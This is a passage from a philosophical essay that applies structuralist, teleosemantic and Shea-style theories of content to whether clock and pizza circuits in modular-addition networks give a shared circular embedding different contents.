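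*Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, a related workshop paper by Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, says that both kinds of transformer contain "both motifs", with pizza units in the first layer and clock interactions in later layers and the logits. This is a fair description if "clock" means any wave in a + b. But a pure pizza circuit also has such waves in its logits, so finding them there does not show that a network multiplied coordinates.

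The side-by-side networks show the clearest contrast among trained networks. Their units have largely independent phases and activity that depends little on a − b, and the networks score like clocks on both measures. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues suggest that the two scores mainly detect whether a unit's phases differ. If so, Zhong and colleagues found a real dimension along which networks vary, but its far end is a torus rather than an ideal clock.

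### What the puzzle can still use

The clock and the pizza are exact algorithms whatever training produces, so a researcher can freeze one circular embedding table and write two sets of later layers for it, one that multiplies coordinates and one that averages. The embeddings are then identical, and the later layers differ exactly as the two algorithms do. This is the cleanest version of the case, but nobody has trained the clock layers, so a theory that derives functions from learning would need some other source for their function, such as the intentions of the person who wrote them.

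A second comparison could use two trained networks, one that adds its embeddings and one that places them side by side. The first network's reader receives only the average of the two embeddings, while the second's receives both separately. Zhong and colleagues found that side-by-side networks were less likely to have circular embeddings, so a researcher would have to select runs with circular embeddings and then match frequencies between the two networks. The two learned readers would then factor the same map differently, though neither would be a clock.

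For transformers with constant and ordinary attention, "pizza" and "clock" are best treated as two tendencies. Most of the evidence suggests that both designs mainly add, and that ordinary attention contributes products in varying amounts. Anyone who holds that pizza and clock circuits give the circle different contents must say how large the contribution from products has to be to change the content, or accept that content can change by degrees.

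## Assigning content from the structure of the circle

Suppose a researcher copies a frozen circular embedding table and attaches a clock circuit to one copy and a pizza circuit to the other. On the simplest account of what the circles represent, embeddings represent things because the relations among the embeddings match the relations among those things, much as distances on a map match distances on the ground. On this account, the choice of circuit doesn't affect what the circles represent.

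### Resemblance between relations

*Notes towards a structuralist theory of mental representation* (O'Brien and Opie, 2004) bases content on this kind of matching. A paint chip resembles a wall by having the same colour, but a brain state that represents red is not itself red. O'Brien and Opie therefore appeal to second-order resemblance, in which the relations among the vehicles match the relations among the things they represent, even if the vehicles and those things have no properties in common. They also hold that a vehicle that resembles something represents it only if the system interprets the vehicle. One way to combine these conditions is to say that the system's interpretation determines whether the circle represents anything, and the resemblance determines what it represents.

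Artiga, in *Understanding Structural Representations*, gives a definition that many philosophers share. A set of vehicles with a relation V structurally corresponds to a set of things with a relation H if some function f maps the vehicles onto the things so that, for every two vehicles,

V(v₁, v₂) if and only if H(f(v₁), f(v₂)).

On the 12-hour face with k = 1, the vehicles are the twelve embedding vectors. Let V hold between two vectors when the second lies 30° further round the circle than the first, and let H hold between two numbers when the second is one more than the first modulo 12. If f maps each vector to its number, then V holds between two vectors exactly when H holds between their numbers. For example, V holds between the vectors for 12 and 1, and H holds between 12 and 1 because 1 is one more than 12 modulo 12.

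The circle is a structure of the whole set of twelve embedding vectors. When the network adds 10 and 3, only two of those vectors occur, and neither contains a circle. Millikan (2021), in *Review of Cummins Representations, Targets and Attitudes*, describes the same arrangement in honeybees, whose dances indicate the direction of nectar relative to the sun. A single dance has little internal structure, but turning it by 20° corresponds to turning the direction of the nectar by 20°. Similarly, turning an embedding vector by 30° corresponds to adding one.

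### Cummins on content and targets

In *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes*, the philosopher Robert Cummins (1996) develops a version of this account in which use determines a representation's target, the thing it is supposed to represent, rather than its content. In his example, a chess program has to represent the position that a series of moves would produce. It mistakenly builds a matrix for a different position, a stalemate, and so rejects the move it was evaluating. The matrix's target is the position the program had to represent, and its content is the stalemate. Cummins holds that error is a mismatch between target and content.

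The target depends on what Cummins calls an intender, a mechanism whose function is to represent a particular thing. For example, a chess program might treat any matrix stored in the variable CURRENT_POSITION as the current position. If it stored the same matrix in a variable for the position three moves later, the matrix would have a different target but the same content.

Cummins holds that a representation's content is intrinsic to it and independent of its use. Content consists in isomorphism, a one-to-one structural correspondence. According to Millikan, Cummins accepts that a single representation has as many contents as there are things isomorphic to it, and that none of them has priority. Millikan also complains that Cummins usually looks for the structure inside a single representation, such as a street map. To apply his theory to an embedding, we have to treat the whole embedding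 table as a single representation.

In an adding network, the step that embeds the first number could be an intender whose target is that number. For 10 + 3, the target is 10, and the content of the resulting vector depends on the circle.

### Why equal circles would have equal content

If the clock and the pizza have the same embedding table, every relation among the vectors is the same in both networks. The two circles are therefore isomorphic to the same things, and on Cummins's theory they have the same content. The networks differ only in how they use the circle. Likewise, if the walker and the surveyor carry copies of the same stretched map, both maps misrepresent distance, though the error causes problems only for the surveyor.

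This view clearly explains where mistakes come from. In *More about Error*, a chapter of the same book, Cummins distinguishes what a set of representations can express from a system's ability to exploit it. Galileo, for example, used areas to represent distances travelled. When acceleration was not uniform, the shapes had a curved side. Their areas still represented the distances, but the geometry of the time had no way to compare them.

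Both kinds of limit occur on the 12-hour face. A circle with frequency 3 puts 1, 5 and 9 at the same point, so no reader that has only this circle can distinguish them. Cummins calls the resulting mistakes forced errors. With frequency 1, each number has its own point, and a clock computes both 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 correctly. A pizza with only this circle cannot distinguish the two sums because it cannot use a difference that is present in the embeddings.

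Someone who thinks use determines content may find it harder to call this a mistake. Cummins imagines a defender of such a view insisting that the chess program is playing another game, "schess", perfectly, rather than playing chess badly. We could similarly describe the pizza circuit as perfectly performing an operation that gives 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 the same answer. This objection is strong against theories that appeal to everything a system does, but weaker against those that appeal to what training selected the system to do, because the training data contain the correct sums.

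Cummins has a different objection to theories based on selection. An animal's internal map is useful because it matches the animal's surroundings, and its usefulness does not create the match. If we define a correct representation as one that leads to success, we can no longer explain the success by saying that the representation is correct.

O'Brien's *How Does Mind Matter?* gives another reason to assign content from structure. The brain produces behaviour through its intrinsic properties, but most philosophers think that mental content depends partly on things outside the brain, which makes it hard to see how content could affect behaviour. O'Brien argues that we need resemblance to explain how it does. A vehicle's structure is intrinsic to it and can affect later processing, and the vehicle resembles what it represents because of that same structure.

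In the clock, the vector for 3 turns the other vector by 90°, and the answer is right because 90° is three steps of 30°. In the pizza, the average of the two vectors falls on the right line because the same angles match the same steps. This match between angles and steps therefore helps explain why both circuits succeed. If the circle had a different content for each circuit, we would need two explanations where one seems to be enough.

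I think this argument establishes less than it appears to, since a critic can accept the whole explanation but call it geometric. The argument shows that the match between angles and numbers matters in both networks. It doesn't show that the match is enough to give the circle content, and the main reason to doubt this is that such matches arise easily.

### The circle matches too many things

The twelve points on a clock face correspond to the numbers modulo 12, but also to the hours, the months of the year and the twelve compass directions 30° apart. A circle for p = 7 fits the days of the week. Each of these sets has a natural cyclic order, which its circle matches exactly.

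If any relation can count, there is no limit to the number of correspondences. For example, we could assign one of twelve cups to each point and define a relation that holds between two cups whenever their points are 30° apart. The cups would then correspond structurally to the circle. Williams traces this worry back at least to the mathematician Max Newman in 1928. Millikan points out more generally that we have to specify the objects and relations on both sides before it makes sense to ask whether two things are isomorphic. In *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement*, Shea raises a related doubt about whether the isomorphisms in Millikan's own theory explain anything substantive.

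A structuralist can exclude the cups by counting only relations we could identify without first making the assignment. But this does not exclude the hours, months and directions, whose order has nothing to do with the network.

Even if we knew that the circle represented numbers, we could not work out from its structure which point stood for which number, because no point on a circle is special. If the vector for 3 stood for 4, the vector for 4 stood for 5, and so on round the circle, neighbouring points would still stand for neighbouring numbers. If we match only distances, all 118 rotations and reflections counted earlier for p = 59 give equally good assignments.

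The frequency makes this problem worse, because neighbouring points on the circle need not belong to successive inputs. With frequency 17 and p = 59, the vectors that follow the one for input 0 around the circle belong to inputs 7 and 14. If neighbouring points stand for successive numbers and the vector for 0 stands for 0, then the vector for 7 stands for 1, the vector for 14 stands for 2, and the vector for 3 stands for 51, because 3 × 17 = 51. Nothing in the circle itself rules out this assignment, though it would be strange to conclude that a network that adds 3 correctly represents it as 51.

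Without labels, a circle with frequency 17 in one network and a circle with frequency 3 in another are the same regular polygon, so a purely structural theory gives them the same content. Matching labelled distances is a stricter standard, but it relies on which input produces which vector as well as on structure.

### What the computation and the tokens add

An obvious remedy is to include the sums that the network computes. This rules out every rotation that changes the labels, because shifting them all turns true sums into false ones.

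Requiring the sums to be true doesn't rule out relabeling the numbers by multiplication. On the 12-hour face, multiplying every number by 5 turns 10 + 3 = 1 into 2 + 3 = 5, which is also true. If we also require the distances to match, we can still swap each number with its negative, which turns 10 + 3 = 1 into 2 + 9 = 11. So the circle and the computation don't determine whether the vector at 90° stands for 3 or for 9.

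The content of each vector must depend partly on its links to the input and output tokens, which are the symbols that the network receives and produces. For example, input token 3 always produces the vector at 90°, which distinguishes that vector from the one for token 9.

But these links connect the vector only to the token, and we still need a reason to take token 3 to mean three. The network receives the token as a one in a particular place in a list. The complete table of correct sums doesn't settle what the tokens mean either, because it has the same symmetries as addition. If we multiply all the numbers in the table by 5, every entry becomes another correct entry. The meaning of the tokens comes at least partly from the people who named them, unless some further fact about the network can fix it.

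None of this gives the clock and pizza circles different contents. With the same embedding table, the two networks have the same links from input tokens to vectors. The links to output tokens pass through the reader, so a structuralist who relies on them admits that use helps to fix content. But both readers connect the same pairs of vectors to the same answers, apart from any mistakes the pizza makes, so the circles still have the same content when use fixes the labels in this way.

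### How far targets help

Targets help with the first problem, that the circle matches too many kinds of thing. If the function of the embedding step is to represent the numbers in a sum, it doesn't matter that the circle also fits the months, because the network never applies it to months. This is presumably why Cummins, as Millikan quotes him, thinks multiple contents cause no trouble as long as they are not "indiscriminate".

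Cummins's targets are less helpful in deciding which point stands for which number. Suppose a fault swaps the vectors for 3 and 5 on the 12-hour face. The network now answers 10 + 3 with 3 instead of 1. We would like to say that the target was 3 but the content was 5. But the swap leaves the same twelve points in the same places, so the set is isomorphic to the numbers in all the same ways as before. To find an error, Cummins needs a rule that makes the point at 150° stand for 5, and the target does not supply one.

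Millikan raises the same objection to the chess example. The program's matrix could represent any position on the board, given a suitable rule for reading it. The obvious rule to choose is the one the program is designed to use, but Cummins cannot choose it on that basis without making content depend on use.

He could label each vector by its input token. This would reveal the swap, because the vectors for 2 and 3 would be 90° apart instead of 30°. But it would miss a fault that moved every vector one step round the circle. The vector for 10 would then lie at 330° and the vector for 3 at 120°. The clock would add these angles to get 90°, the position of 3. The pizza's average would lie at 45°, and doubling that also gives 90°. Both networks would output 3 instead of 1, although the distances between the labelled vectors would all still be correct.

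Millikan makes the general objection that Cummins's theory allows a representation to be correct even if it is upside down relative to the system that uses it, and even if the system breaks down as a result. A defender might accept this and compare the shifted circle to an accurate map held upside down. That comparison is reasonable, but an engineer could repair the network either by turning the circle back or by changing the output weights, and nothing in the circle shows whether it or the weights were wrong.

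So where zero is on the circle seems to depend on the circuit that reads the embedding, or at least on something other than the circle's structure. The clock and pizza circuits don't differ here either, since the same shift produces the same wrong answer in both. Anyone who thinks the embedding has different contents in the two circuits has to show that content depends on how a circuit finds the sum, not only on which answer it gives.

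### Structural correspondence in language models

The same problem arises in larger models, where the rival contents are easier to tell apart. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, asks whether a model trained only on text can represent anything beyond text. Researchers have found, for example, that the activations produced by colour words have roughly the same pattern of similarities as the colours themselves. But the way people use colour words may also have this pattern, so the model could be relying on the match with text, and the match with colour could be a side effect.

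Drawing on Shea's work, Williams concludes that a correspondence grounds content only if the system exploits it. Later processing must respond to the relations among the vehicles, and the system's success must depend on how well those relations match the things in question. Neurons might differ slightly in hue in a way that matches something in the world, but the brain does not respond to their hue. Distances in a frog's neural activity might by chance match distances between asteroids, but that match would not explain how the frog catches flies.

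The first condition would exclude a reader that identified each embedding vector separately and retrieved the answer from a memorised list. Such a reader would use the vectors but not the relations among them, a distinction that Artiga also draws. On Cummins's theory, the circle would have the same content for this reader as for the clock. That seems hard to accept, because the memorised list would work just as well if the vectors were scattered at random. The clock and pizza circuits do not raise this difficulty, since both depend on the angles between the vectors.

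To test the second condition, Williams proposes adjusting a model's internal geometry to match one candidate more closely than the other, then seeing which change improves performance more. For instance, text may connect Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, so a geometry based on capital cities would differ from one based on word use. Chen and colleagues (2023) did part of this experiment. They pushed two models' activations away from the values corresponding to a city's true location, and the models became worse at naming the city's country. Williams points out that they did not compare this with the effect of disturbing a match with text.

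The experiment only works if the candidate contents differ in structure. The numbers modulo 12 and the hours on a 12-hour clock face have the same cyclic structure, so no change to the circle could match one better than the other. We would instead have to consider what counts as success, which Williams thinks depends on training. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków but most people went on writing "Warsaw", a model trained only to predict text would still succeed by answering "Warsaw", while a model also trained to give true answers would fail if it did so. By this standard, an adding network succeeds when it produces the token that its training data marked as correct. This is a reason to assign it sums rather than months as content, but it doesn't rule out the relabellings by multiplication.

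In *The Concept of Representation in ML* (July 2026), Landau and Keren question the step from similar geometry to shared content. They respond to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis of Huh and colleagues (2024), which holds that the internal geometries of large models become more alike because the models increasingly approximate a single underlying reality. The evidence for it comes from kernel alignment, which compares how similar each pair of inputs is inside one model with how similar the same pair is inside another.

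By this measure, a clock and a pizza with the same circle are perfectly aligned. If the circle has radius 1, the similarity between the vectors for a and b, measured by their dot product, is cos w(a − b) in both networks. Landau and Keren report that some of the alignment in large models may be accidental, because larger models have more opportunities for chance matches. This concern does not apply here, because the two networks have identical embedding tables.

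Their philosophical worry still applies, because alignment cannot show why a state represents one thing and not another that also causes it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. Landau and Keren suggest examining what a state does within the system, including how downstream parts of the model use it.

Their argument shows only that alignment is not enough to establish shared content, not that the contents differ. A follower of Cummins would answer that two circles with the same structure have the same content by definition. That answer is unattractive because the same circle can be matched to many different things. But anyone who assigns content by the downstream layers instead still needs a reason to think that averaging two vectors and multiplying their coordinates give those vectors different contents, when both lead to the same sum.

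## Assigning content from the consumer

The philosopher Ruth Millikan developed the best-known theory that ties a representation's content to the system that uses it, in *Language, Thought and Other Biological Categories* (1984) and the article "Biosemantics" (1989). The most natural way of applying the theory gives the circle the same content in clock and pizza circuits, although we might expect different contents because the theory looks to the system that uses the representation.

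### The bee dance

The angle of a honeybee's dance to the vertical matches the angle between the nectar and the sun, and the bees that watch fly off toward the nectar. Millikan calls the dancer the producer of the representation and the watching bees its consumers.

Producers and consumers both have proper functions. A thing's proper function is, roughly, an effect that earlier things of its kind had and that helps explain why the kind still exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of the heart, which pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Only the pumping helped animals survive and reproduce, so only pumping is the heart's function. Similarly, the function of the watching bees' response to a dance is to get them to nectar.

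A Normal explanation describes how earlier things of the same kind performed their function, and Normal conditions are the conditions that explanation mentions. The capital letter distinguishes this sense from "average". Most sperm have never reached an egg, but the Normal explanation of a sperm's tail concerns the few that did.

Millikan (1995), in *A Bet With Peacocke*, explains how content follows from this. The explanation of the bees' past successes always starts from the fact that there was nectar in the place that a certain rule maps the dance to. This mapping rule gives the dance its content. A dance at 40° to the vertical represents nectar at 40° from the sun. If there is no nectar there, the dance is false, even if a strong wind happens to blow the bees onto another patch of flowers.

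The dancers, as producers, must also vary the dance systematically with the position of the nectar, and evolution must have adapted dancers and watchers to each other.

### What the isomorphism requirement adds

Millikan also requires an isomorphism, so that changes in the representation correspond to changes in what it represents. She sometimes treats this isomorphism as the basic representation relation and says that functions are needed only to explain error. If that were right, her theory would face the same difficulty as Cummins's, because a circle is isomorphic to too many things.

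Shea argues that the consumers' functions alone determine content. In his simplified example, the number of waggles in a dance gives the distance to the nectar. Bees that see one waggle fly 300 metres, those that see two fly 150, and those that see three fly 100, so the distance is 300 metres divided by the number of waggles. Suppose the bees had instead flown 75, 300 and 60 metres, in no particular pattern. If the dancers' waggles had gone with nectar at those distances often enough, the dances would have represented those distances. This irregular code is also an isomorphism, because we can always define some operation on the distances that corresponds to adding a waggle. Requiring an isomorphism therefore excludes no mapping, and the consumers' behaviour determines which one gives the dances their content.

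Millikan's theory helps with the circle of frequency 17, whose structure alone doesn't determine whether the vector for 3 stands for 3 or for 51. On this theory, the vector stands for whatever number has to be present for the reader to succeed, regardless of its neighbours on the circle. But then vectors scattered at random could have the same contents as those on the circle, if their reader had memorised every sum.

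Shea does think regular codes have an advantage, since they extend to new cases. A dance may combine a familiar direction and a familiar distance in a way that no earlier bee has danced, and it still has a definite content. Networks often receive new combinations too. Nanda and colleagues trained theirs on 30 per cent of the pairs, so each of the 113 numbers came first in about 34 training pairs, and an unseen pair was a new combination of two familiar vectors.

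### Whether training supplies functions

Natural selection did not shape an adding network, so the theory applies only if something else can supply functions. In *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing*, Pain and Mann (2024) accept both learning and explicit design as sources of functions. A rat that gets food by pressing a lever learns to press it more often, and Pain and Mann treat the earlier presses as ancestors of the later ones.

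Network training fits this pattern less neatly because it calculates which small change to the weights would improve the answers, rather than trying out rival sets of weights and keeping the best. Still, the weights end up with their values because those values improve the answers, which is the main idea behind proper functions. There is also some competition inside the network, where He and colleagues showed that each unit starts with many frequencies and that one outgrows the rest.

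An individual vector can get its function from the step that produces it. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) calls such functions "derived". A clock circuit written by hand has never been trained, but it could have functions by design.

### The content of the first embedding

In the sum 3 + 10 on a 12-hour clock face, the producer is the step that looks up the vector E(3), at 90°. For now, the consumer is everything after the embedding. Its function is to give the right answer the highest logit, because training kept the weights that did so.

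The Normal explanation of a clock's success is that the vector at 90° occurs when the first number is 3, and the clock turns the other vector by 90°, to the angle for the sum. In a pizza, the vector at 90° also occurs when the first number is 3, and the average of the two vectors then lies on the line for the sum. Both explanations start from the same fact about the input, so the mapping rule is the same, and in both networks E(3) represents that the first number is 3. Strictly, it represents only that one of the numbers is 3, because neither reader depends on their order.

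The theory also handles well the faults that were a problem for Cummins. Suppose every vector in a trained network moves one step round the circle, so that the input 3 produces the vector at 120°. That vector helped the reader in the past when the number was 4, so the network now misrepresents 3 as 4. If the output weights had moved instead, the embeddings would be correct and the fault would be in the reader. The theory can therefore use history to tell apart two faults that look the same from the structure of the circle.

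Errors that cancel don't change the content either. If a fault produced the vectors for 4 and 9 when the inputs were 3 and 10, the network would still output the correct answer, 1, but only by accident, like the bees that the wind blew onto a different patch of flowers.

In modular addition, one of the numbers is 3 exactly when the sum is three steps on from the other number. No training example could therefore favour a reader that needed one of these conditions over a reader that needed the other. This counts against the possible objection that the contents are still subtly different, with E(3) meaning the first condition in the pizza circuit and the second in the clock circuit.

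The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar objection by Jerry Fodor, based on the properties of having three sides and having three angles. One reply is that if the two properties have all the same effects, they are one property, and any difference lies in the vehicle or in how the mind uses it. On this view, the clock and pizza circuits would use the circle differently, but its content would be the same in both.

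### Equal lengths and opposite numbers

To succeed, a pizza circuit requires two conditions that a clock circuit does not. The vectors must have equal lengths, and the two numbers must not be opposite each other on the circle. If these conditions were part of the content, the circle would represent more in a pizza circuit than in a clock circuit.

Length matters because the average of two vectors lies closer to the longer one. If the vector for 3 becomes 8 per cent longer, the average for 3 + 10 moves from 15° to about 23°. Doubling this gives about 46°, which is closer to 2's position than to 1's, so a pizza with exact doubling gets the sum wrong. A clock's result also becomes 8 per cent longer, but it stays at 30°, so the answer is still 1.

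The bees also need many other conditions to succeed, including mild weather and clean air. Millikan excludes these from the content of the dance because the dancers don't vary the dance with the weather, and the watchers don't use the dance to learn about it. The equal length of the vectors on the circle is a background condition of the same kind, because length does not vary with anything in the input.

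The two readers would treat some other vectors differently. A clock would treat a double-length vector at 90° as a 3, but a pizza would not treat it consistently as any number, because the vector's effect would depend on the other input vector. This difference does not affect the contents of the embeddings, because the table contains no such vector.

Opposite numbers are a harder case because they occur in some inputs and not others, unlike a constant background condition. On a 12-hour face, one ordered pair in twelve is opposite, and a pizza circuit with a single circle can use the vector for 3 reliably only if the other number is not 9. Critics of Millikan raise the same kind of problem about frogs. Snapping at a fly does a frog no good if a crow is standing nearby, so it seems that the frog's visual state should represent food with no crow around.

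Millikan's requirement on producers explains why the vector for 3 doesn't also represent that the other number isn't 9. The embedding step looks up each number separately, so it produces the same vector for 3 whether the other number is 9 or 4. It can't make the vector depend on the absence of 9, so this absence is not part of what the vector represents. When a pizza with one circle fails on 3 + 9, both embeddings are therefore correct, and the error is only in the circuit that reads them. We couldn't reach this result by saying that content includes only what varies with the representation, because the forbidden number does vary with the vector. It is 9 for 3 and 10 for 4.

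### If production fixes the content

This answer gives the producer a larger role than Millikan's theory is usually thought to give it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she held in 1989 that how a representation is produced is irrelevant to its content. In *A Bet With Peacocke*, Millikan says that her 1984 book made the producer's role clear but "Biosemantics" played it down.

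Shea has proposed a further condition on inputs, which Millikan discusses in a reply to him. The condition requires simple representations to carry correlational information, meaning they tend to occur together with what they represent. An embedding table easily meets it, because the table gives the same vector every time it receives the same number.

Karen Neander argues that the way a simple sensory representation is produced determines its content. On her theory, a visual state represents red if the visual system has the function of producing that state in response to red. She and Millikan disagree most clearly about a frog that snaps at flies. Millikan says that the frog's visual state represents food, because only food explains why snapping was useful. Neander says that it represents something small, dark and moving, because the frog's eyes and brain respond to those features and cannot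 detect nutritional value. Her book *A mark of the mental* (2017) defends this kind of theory for nonconceptual sensory-perceptual representations, so we would have to extend it to cover an embedding table.

The embedding step responds to a one at a particular position in the input list. Under Neander's theory, E(3) therefore seems to represent the presence of the token 3. Under Millikan's theory, it could represent the number three, if the number is what explains the reader's success. This disagreement resembles the one about the frog, and it is the same for clock and pizza circuits.

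Training the embedding table together with its reader complicates this result, because each correction to the vector for 3 passes back through the reader's weights. In a pizza circuit, training keeps the vector in place because averaging it gives correct sums, while in a clock circuit, training keeps it there because multiplying its coordinates gives correct sums. So the producer's history includes how the reader uses the vector.

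Neander can accept this without concluding that the contents differ. The philosopher Paul Pietroski imagined creatures called kimu that inherit a mechanism for detecting red. They like the sight of red, so they climb a hill every morning to see it, which happens to keep them away from predators in the valley. The mechanism spread only because it protected them from predators. On Neander's theory, their inner state still represents red, because the mechanism responds to red. In the same way, the reason a response to the token 3 was useful need not be part of what the vector represents.

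Copying a frozen table causes a different problem for Millikan's theory. If a researcher takes a table that trained with a pizza and writes a clock to read it, the clock is adapted to the table but not vice versa. On a strict interpretation of the theory, the table's vectors might represent nothing for the clock. If design can be a source of functions, it seems more reasonable to say that the researcher's decision to combine the two provides the cooperation the theory requires. Still, the functions are most open to dispute in this comparison, the one in which the circles match exactly.

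### Which layers are the consumer

So far we have treated everything after the embedding as the consumer, but we could choose a smaller part.

One candidate for the consumer is the first step that operates on the vectors, which is averaging in a pizza circuit and attention in a clock circuit that uses attention to multiply. If the step's only function is to average or multiply, it succeeds whatever numbers the vectors stand for, so its success sets no condition for the vectors to be correct and gives them no content. If its function is to help find the sum, it succeeds only when the vectors match the input numbers, and E(3) has the same content as before in both networks.

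The ReLU layer receives the two numbers' embeddings only in combination. In a pizza, it receives their average, which it can use as long as the average lies on the line for the right sum. The average of E(3) and E(10) would therefore represent that the sum is 1. The output layer also receives a vector that depends on both numbers. If either of these layers were the only consumer, E(3) would have no content of its own.

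Some philosophers doubt that a layered system has a definite consumer. In *Teleosemantic Modeling of Cognitive Representations*, Artiga quotes Peter Godfrey-Smith's 2013 observation that we could describe a neuron's firing as sending or receiving a signal, depending on how we divide up the brain. He also discusses Rosa Cao's 2012 argument that most groups of neurons affect only other neurons, and that a group is fully able to act on the world only when it connects external inputs to external outputs. In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea avoids the difficulty by not making content depend on a single consumer.

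Artiga replies that scientists already make testable claims about which part of the brain sends signals to which. For example, they disagree about which of two regions involved in recognising faces sends its results to the other. Some patients with damage to one of these regions can still tell that something is a face, which is evidence against that region being the sender. Researchers have also argued about how large the receiving region is, and distinguished an area that responds to faces from a neighbouring one that responds to bodies. So Artiga sees no reason to think the choice of receiver must be arbitrary.

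He accepts that a simple chain of one sender and one receiver is a poor model of the brain, and suggests borrowing more complex models from evolutionary game theory. One of these, by Brian Skyrms, has two senders, one receiver and four possible situations, numbered one to four. One sender can tell whether the situation is one of the first two, and the other whether its number is odd. The receiver needs both signals to act correctly. An adding network has a similar arrangement. On a 12-hour face, the first vector narrows 144 pairs down to 12, and the second narrows them down to one. Each vector can have its own content even though neither alone determines the sum.

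Artiga's reply works better for identifying the boundaries between layers than for choosing the consumer. An engineer can read the boundaries from the network's code, and signals travel in only one direction. But training uses the same final score for every layer, so we cannot determine from the boundaries which consumer's success fixes the content.

Pain and Mann can treat neighbouring levels of a hierarchy as sender and receiver because they are discussing predictive processing, a theory in which each level of the brain reduces its own prediction errors. The layers of an adding network have no separate errors to reduce. Only the final answer is right or wrong, so the most natural consumer is the whole later part of the network. Cao's argument also supports this choice.

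### Word embeddings and directions

Mallory's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* applies a consumer-based theory to an algorithm that turns words into vectors. In an earlier talk with the same title, Mallory (2023) used Word2Vec, an early and widely used algorithm of this kind without attention layers.

Mallory concludes that a word embedding both describes and directs, which makes it what Millikan calls a pushmi-pullyu representation. On Mallory's account, the embedding describes facts about the contexts in which the word appears. By analogy, the stored vector for 3 might describe how 3 behaves in sums, for example that it gives 1 when added to 10 and 2 when added to 11. These facts are the same whether the circuit is a clock or a pizza.

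Mallory also separates the content of an embedding from the contents of its features, which is useful for networks with several circles. On a 12-hour face, a circle with frequency 3 puts 1, 5 and 9 at the same point, so it could represent only the remainder when the number is divided by 4. The full embedding could still represent the number itself. Anyone comparing two networks therefore has to compare single circles with single circles, or whole embeddings with whole embeddings.

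According to Mallory, word embeddings also satisfy Millikan's isomorphism requirement, because changes from one embedding to another correspond to changes in content. The circle satisfies it too, since turning a vector by one step corresponds to adding one. If Shea is right that the requirement excludes little, we learn little about what fixes the content in either case from the fact that it is satisfied.

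A consumer theory could most easily distinguish the clock from the pizza by what a representation directs its consumer to do. For E(3), that depends on which part of the network we choose as the consumer.

| Consumer | What E(3) describes | What it directs in a clock | What it directs in a pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step, with the function of helping to find the sum | The first number is 3 | Turn the other vector by 90° | Average the other vector with one at 90° |
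| ReLU layer or output layer alone | Nothing separately | Nothing separately | Nothing separately |
| Everything after the embedding | The first number is 3 | Give the answer that is 3 more than the other number | The same |

Millikan's account of the bees favours the last row. In a passage that Shea quotes from her 1984 book, the dance is supposed to bring the bees to the nectar, but it does not direct the particular wingbeats that take them there. Turning a vector and averaging two vectors seem more like the wingbeats than the destination, because training scored only the answers. To get a difference in content from Millikan's theory, someone would have to explain why a step inside the reader should count as what the vector directs.

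## Assigning content from the correspondence the network exploits

In Shea's theory, the steps inside a reader help determine content, but none of them is singled out as the consumer. Shea starts from how scientists use representations to explain behaviour. For example, a rat finds its way back to food because it correctly represents its own position and the food's, and if it ends up in the wrong place, a misrepresentation explains why. Shea asks what content has to be for such explanations to work.

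He answers that content depends on what a system achieves and on which relations between its internal states and the world it relies on to do so. If clock and pizza circuits get the same sums right by relying on different relations, this theory seems more likely than Cummins's or Millikan's to give the circuits' circles different contents.

### Task functions and exploited relations

An outcome is a task function of a system if the system produces it robustly, meaning across a range of inputs and circumstances, and there is a suitable reason why it does. The reason can be natural selection, learning from feedback, the outcome's contribution to an organism's survival, or deliberate design. Suppose a rat once found food at a certain place in a maze and can now get there from many starting points. Reaching that place is one of its task functions, because the food reinforced its tendency to go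 there.

The rat relies on place cells, hippocampal neurons that each fire when the rat is in a particular location. A cell's firing correlates with many things. Replying to reviewers of his book, Shea imagines a cell that fires at location L, where there is also a small black dot on the floor. The firing makes it likely that the rat is at L and near a dot. But the rat gets fed because setting off from L in a certain direction leads to the food, and the dot is relevant to this explanation only if we add that dots tend to be at L. Shea therefore says that the correlation with L plays an unmediated role in the explanation and the correlation with the dot a mediated one. On his account, only unmediated correlations fix content, so the cell represents L.

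Place cells also show how a relation between vehicles can have content. Cells for nearby places tend to activate each other, even though the cells are not laid out in the brain like a map. Before a rat moves, its place cells fire in sequences that match possible routes. Shea supposes, in line with current evidence, that the rat compares these sequences and follows the route that matches the shortest one. If so, one cell's activating another represents that the two cells' places are close together.

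A system can exploit a structural correspondence only if two conditions are met. The system's processing must be systematically sensitive to the relation between the vehicles, and the matching relation in the world must matter to the system's task functions. Williams drew on these conditions for language models. An exploited correspondence fixes content if it plays an unmediated role in explaining how the system performs those functions. Shea had already argued in *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* (2014) that an isomorphism must be used, and hence usable, to help fix content.

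Many correspondences fail these conditions. Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes, and we could define a relation among the calls that matches how high off the ground each predator usually is. But the monkeys don't compare one call with another, so this relation represents nothing. The conditions also rule out most of the surplus matches that are a problem for Cummins. The circle still matches the months and the twelve cups, but neither has anything to do with a network's success at adding.

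### Later processing without a consumer

Shea gives two reasons for doing without a consumer. First, when a rat plans a route, the firing of one place cell affects the rat's behaviour only in combination with the firing of many others. Second, if each stage of processing were the consumer of the stage before it, the consumer's output would be another representation, and it is unclear how to say when that output succeeds without already knowing what it represents.

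Shea instead assigns contents to all the internal states together. He looks for a condition for each state such that the transitions between states correspond to the relations among the conditions, and this correspondence explains the system's success. Later processing matters because a relation that doesn't affect it can't help explain what the system does.

One of Shea's examples is ALCOVE, a small neural network. We can suppose it learns to sort objects into two boxes. Each node in its middle layer correlates with a particular object and also with that object's category. If these nodes represented the category, the output layer would only represent it again. Shea thinks we explain the network's success better by saying that it first identifies the individual object and then categorises it, so he concludes that the middle nodes represent individual objects.

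### The same task and the same vectors

Both circuits have the task function of giving the right answer the highest logit. A trained network gets this function from learning, and a clock circuit written by hand gets it from design. Shea adds that design can't explain where content originally comes from, because a designer's intentions already have content.

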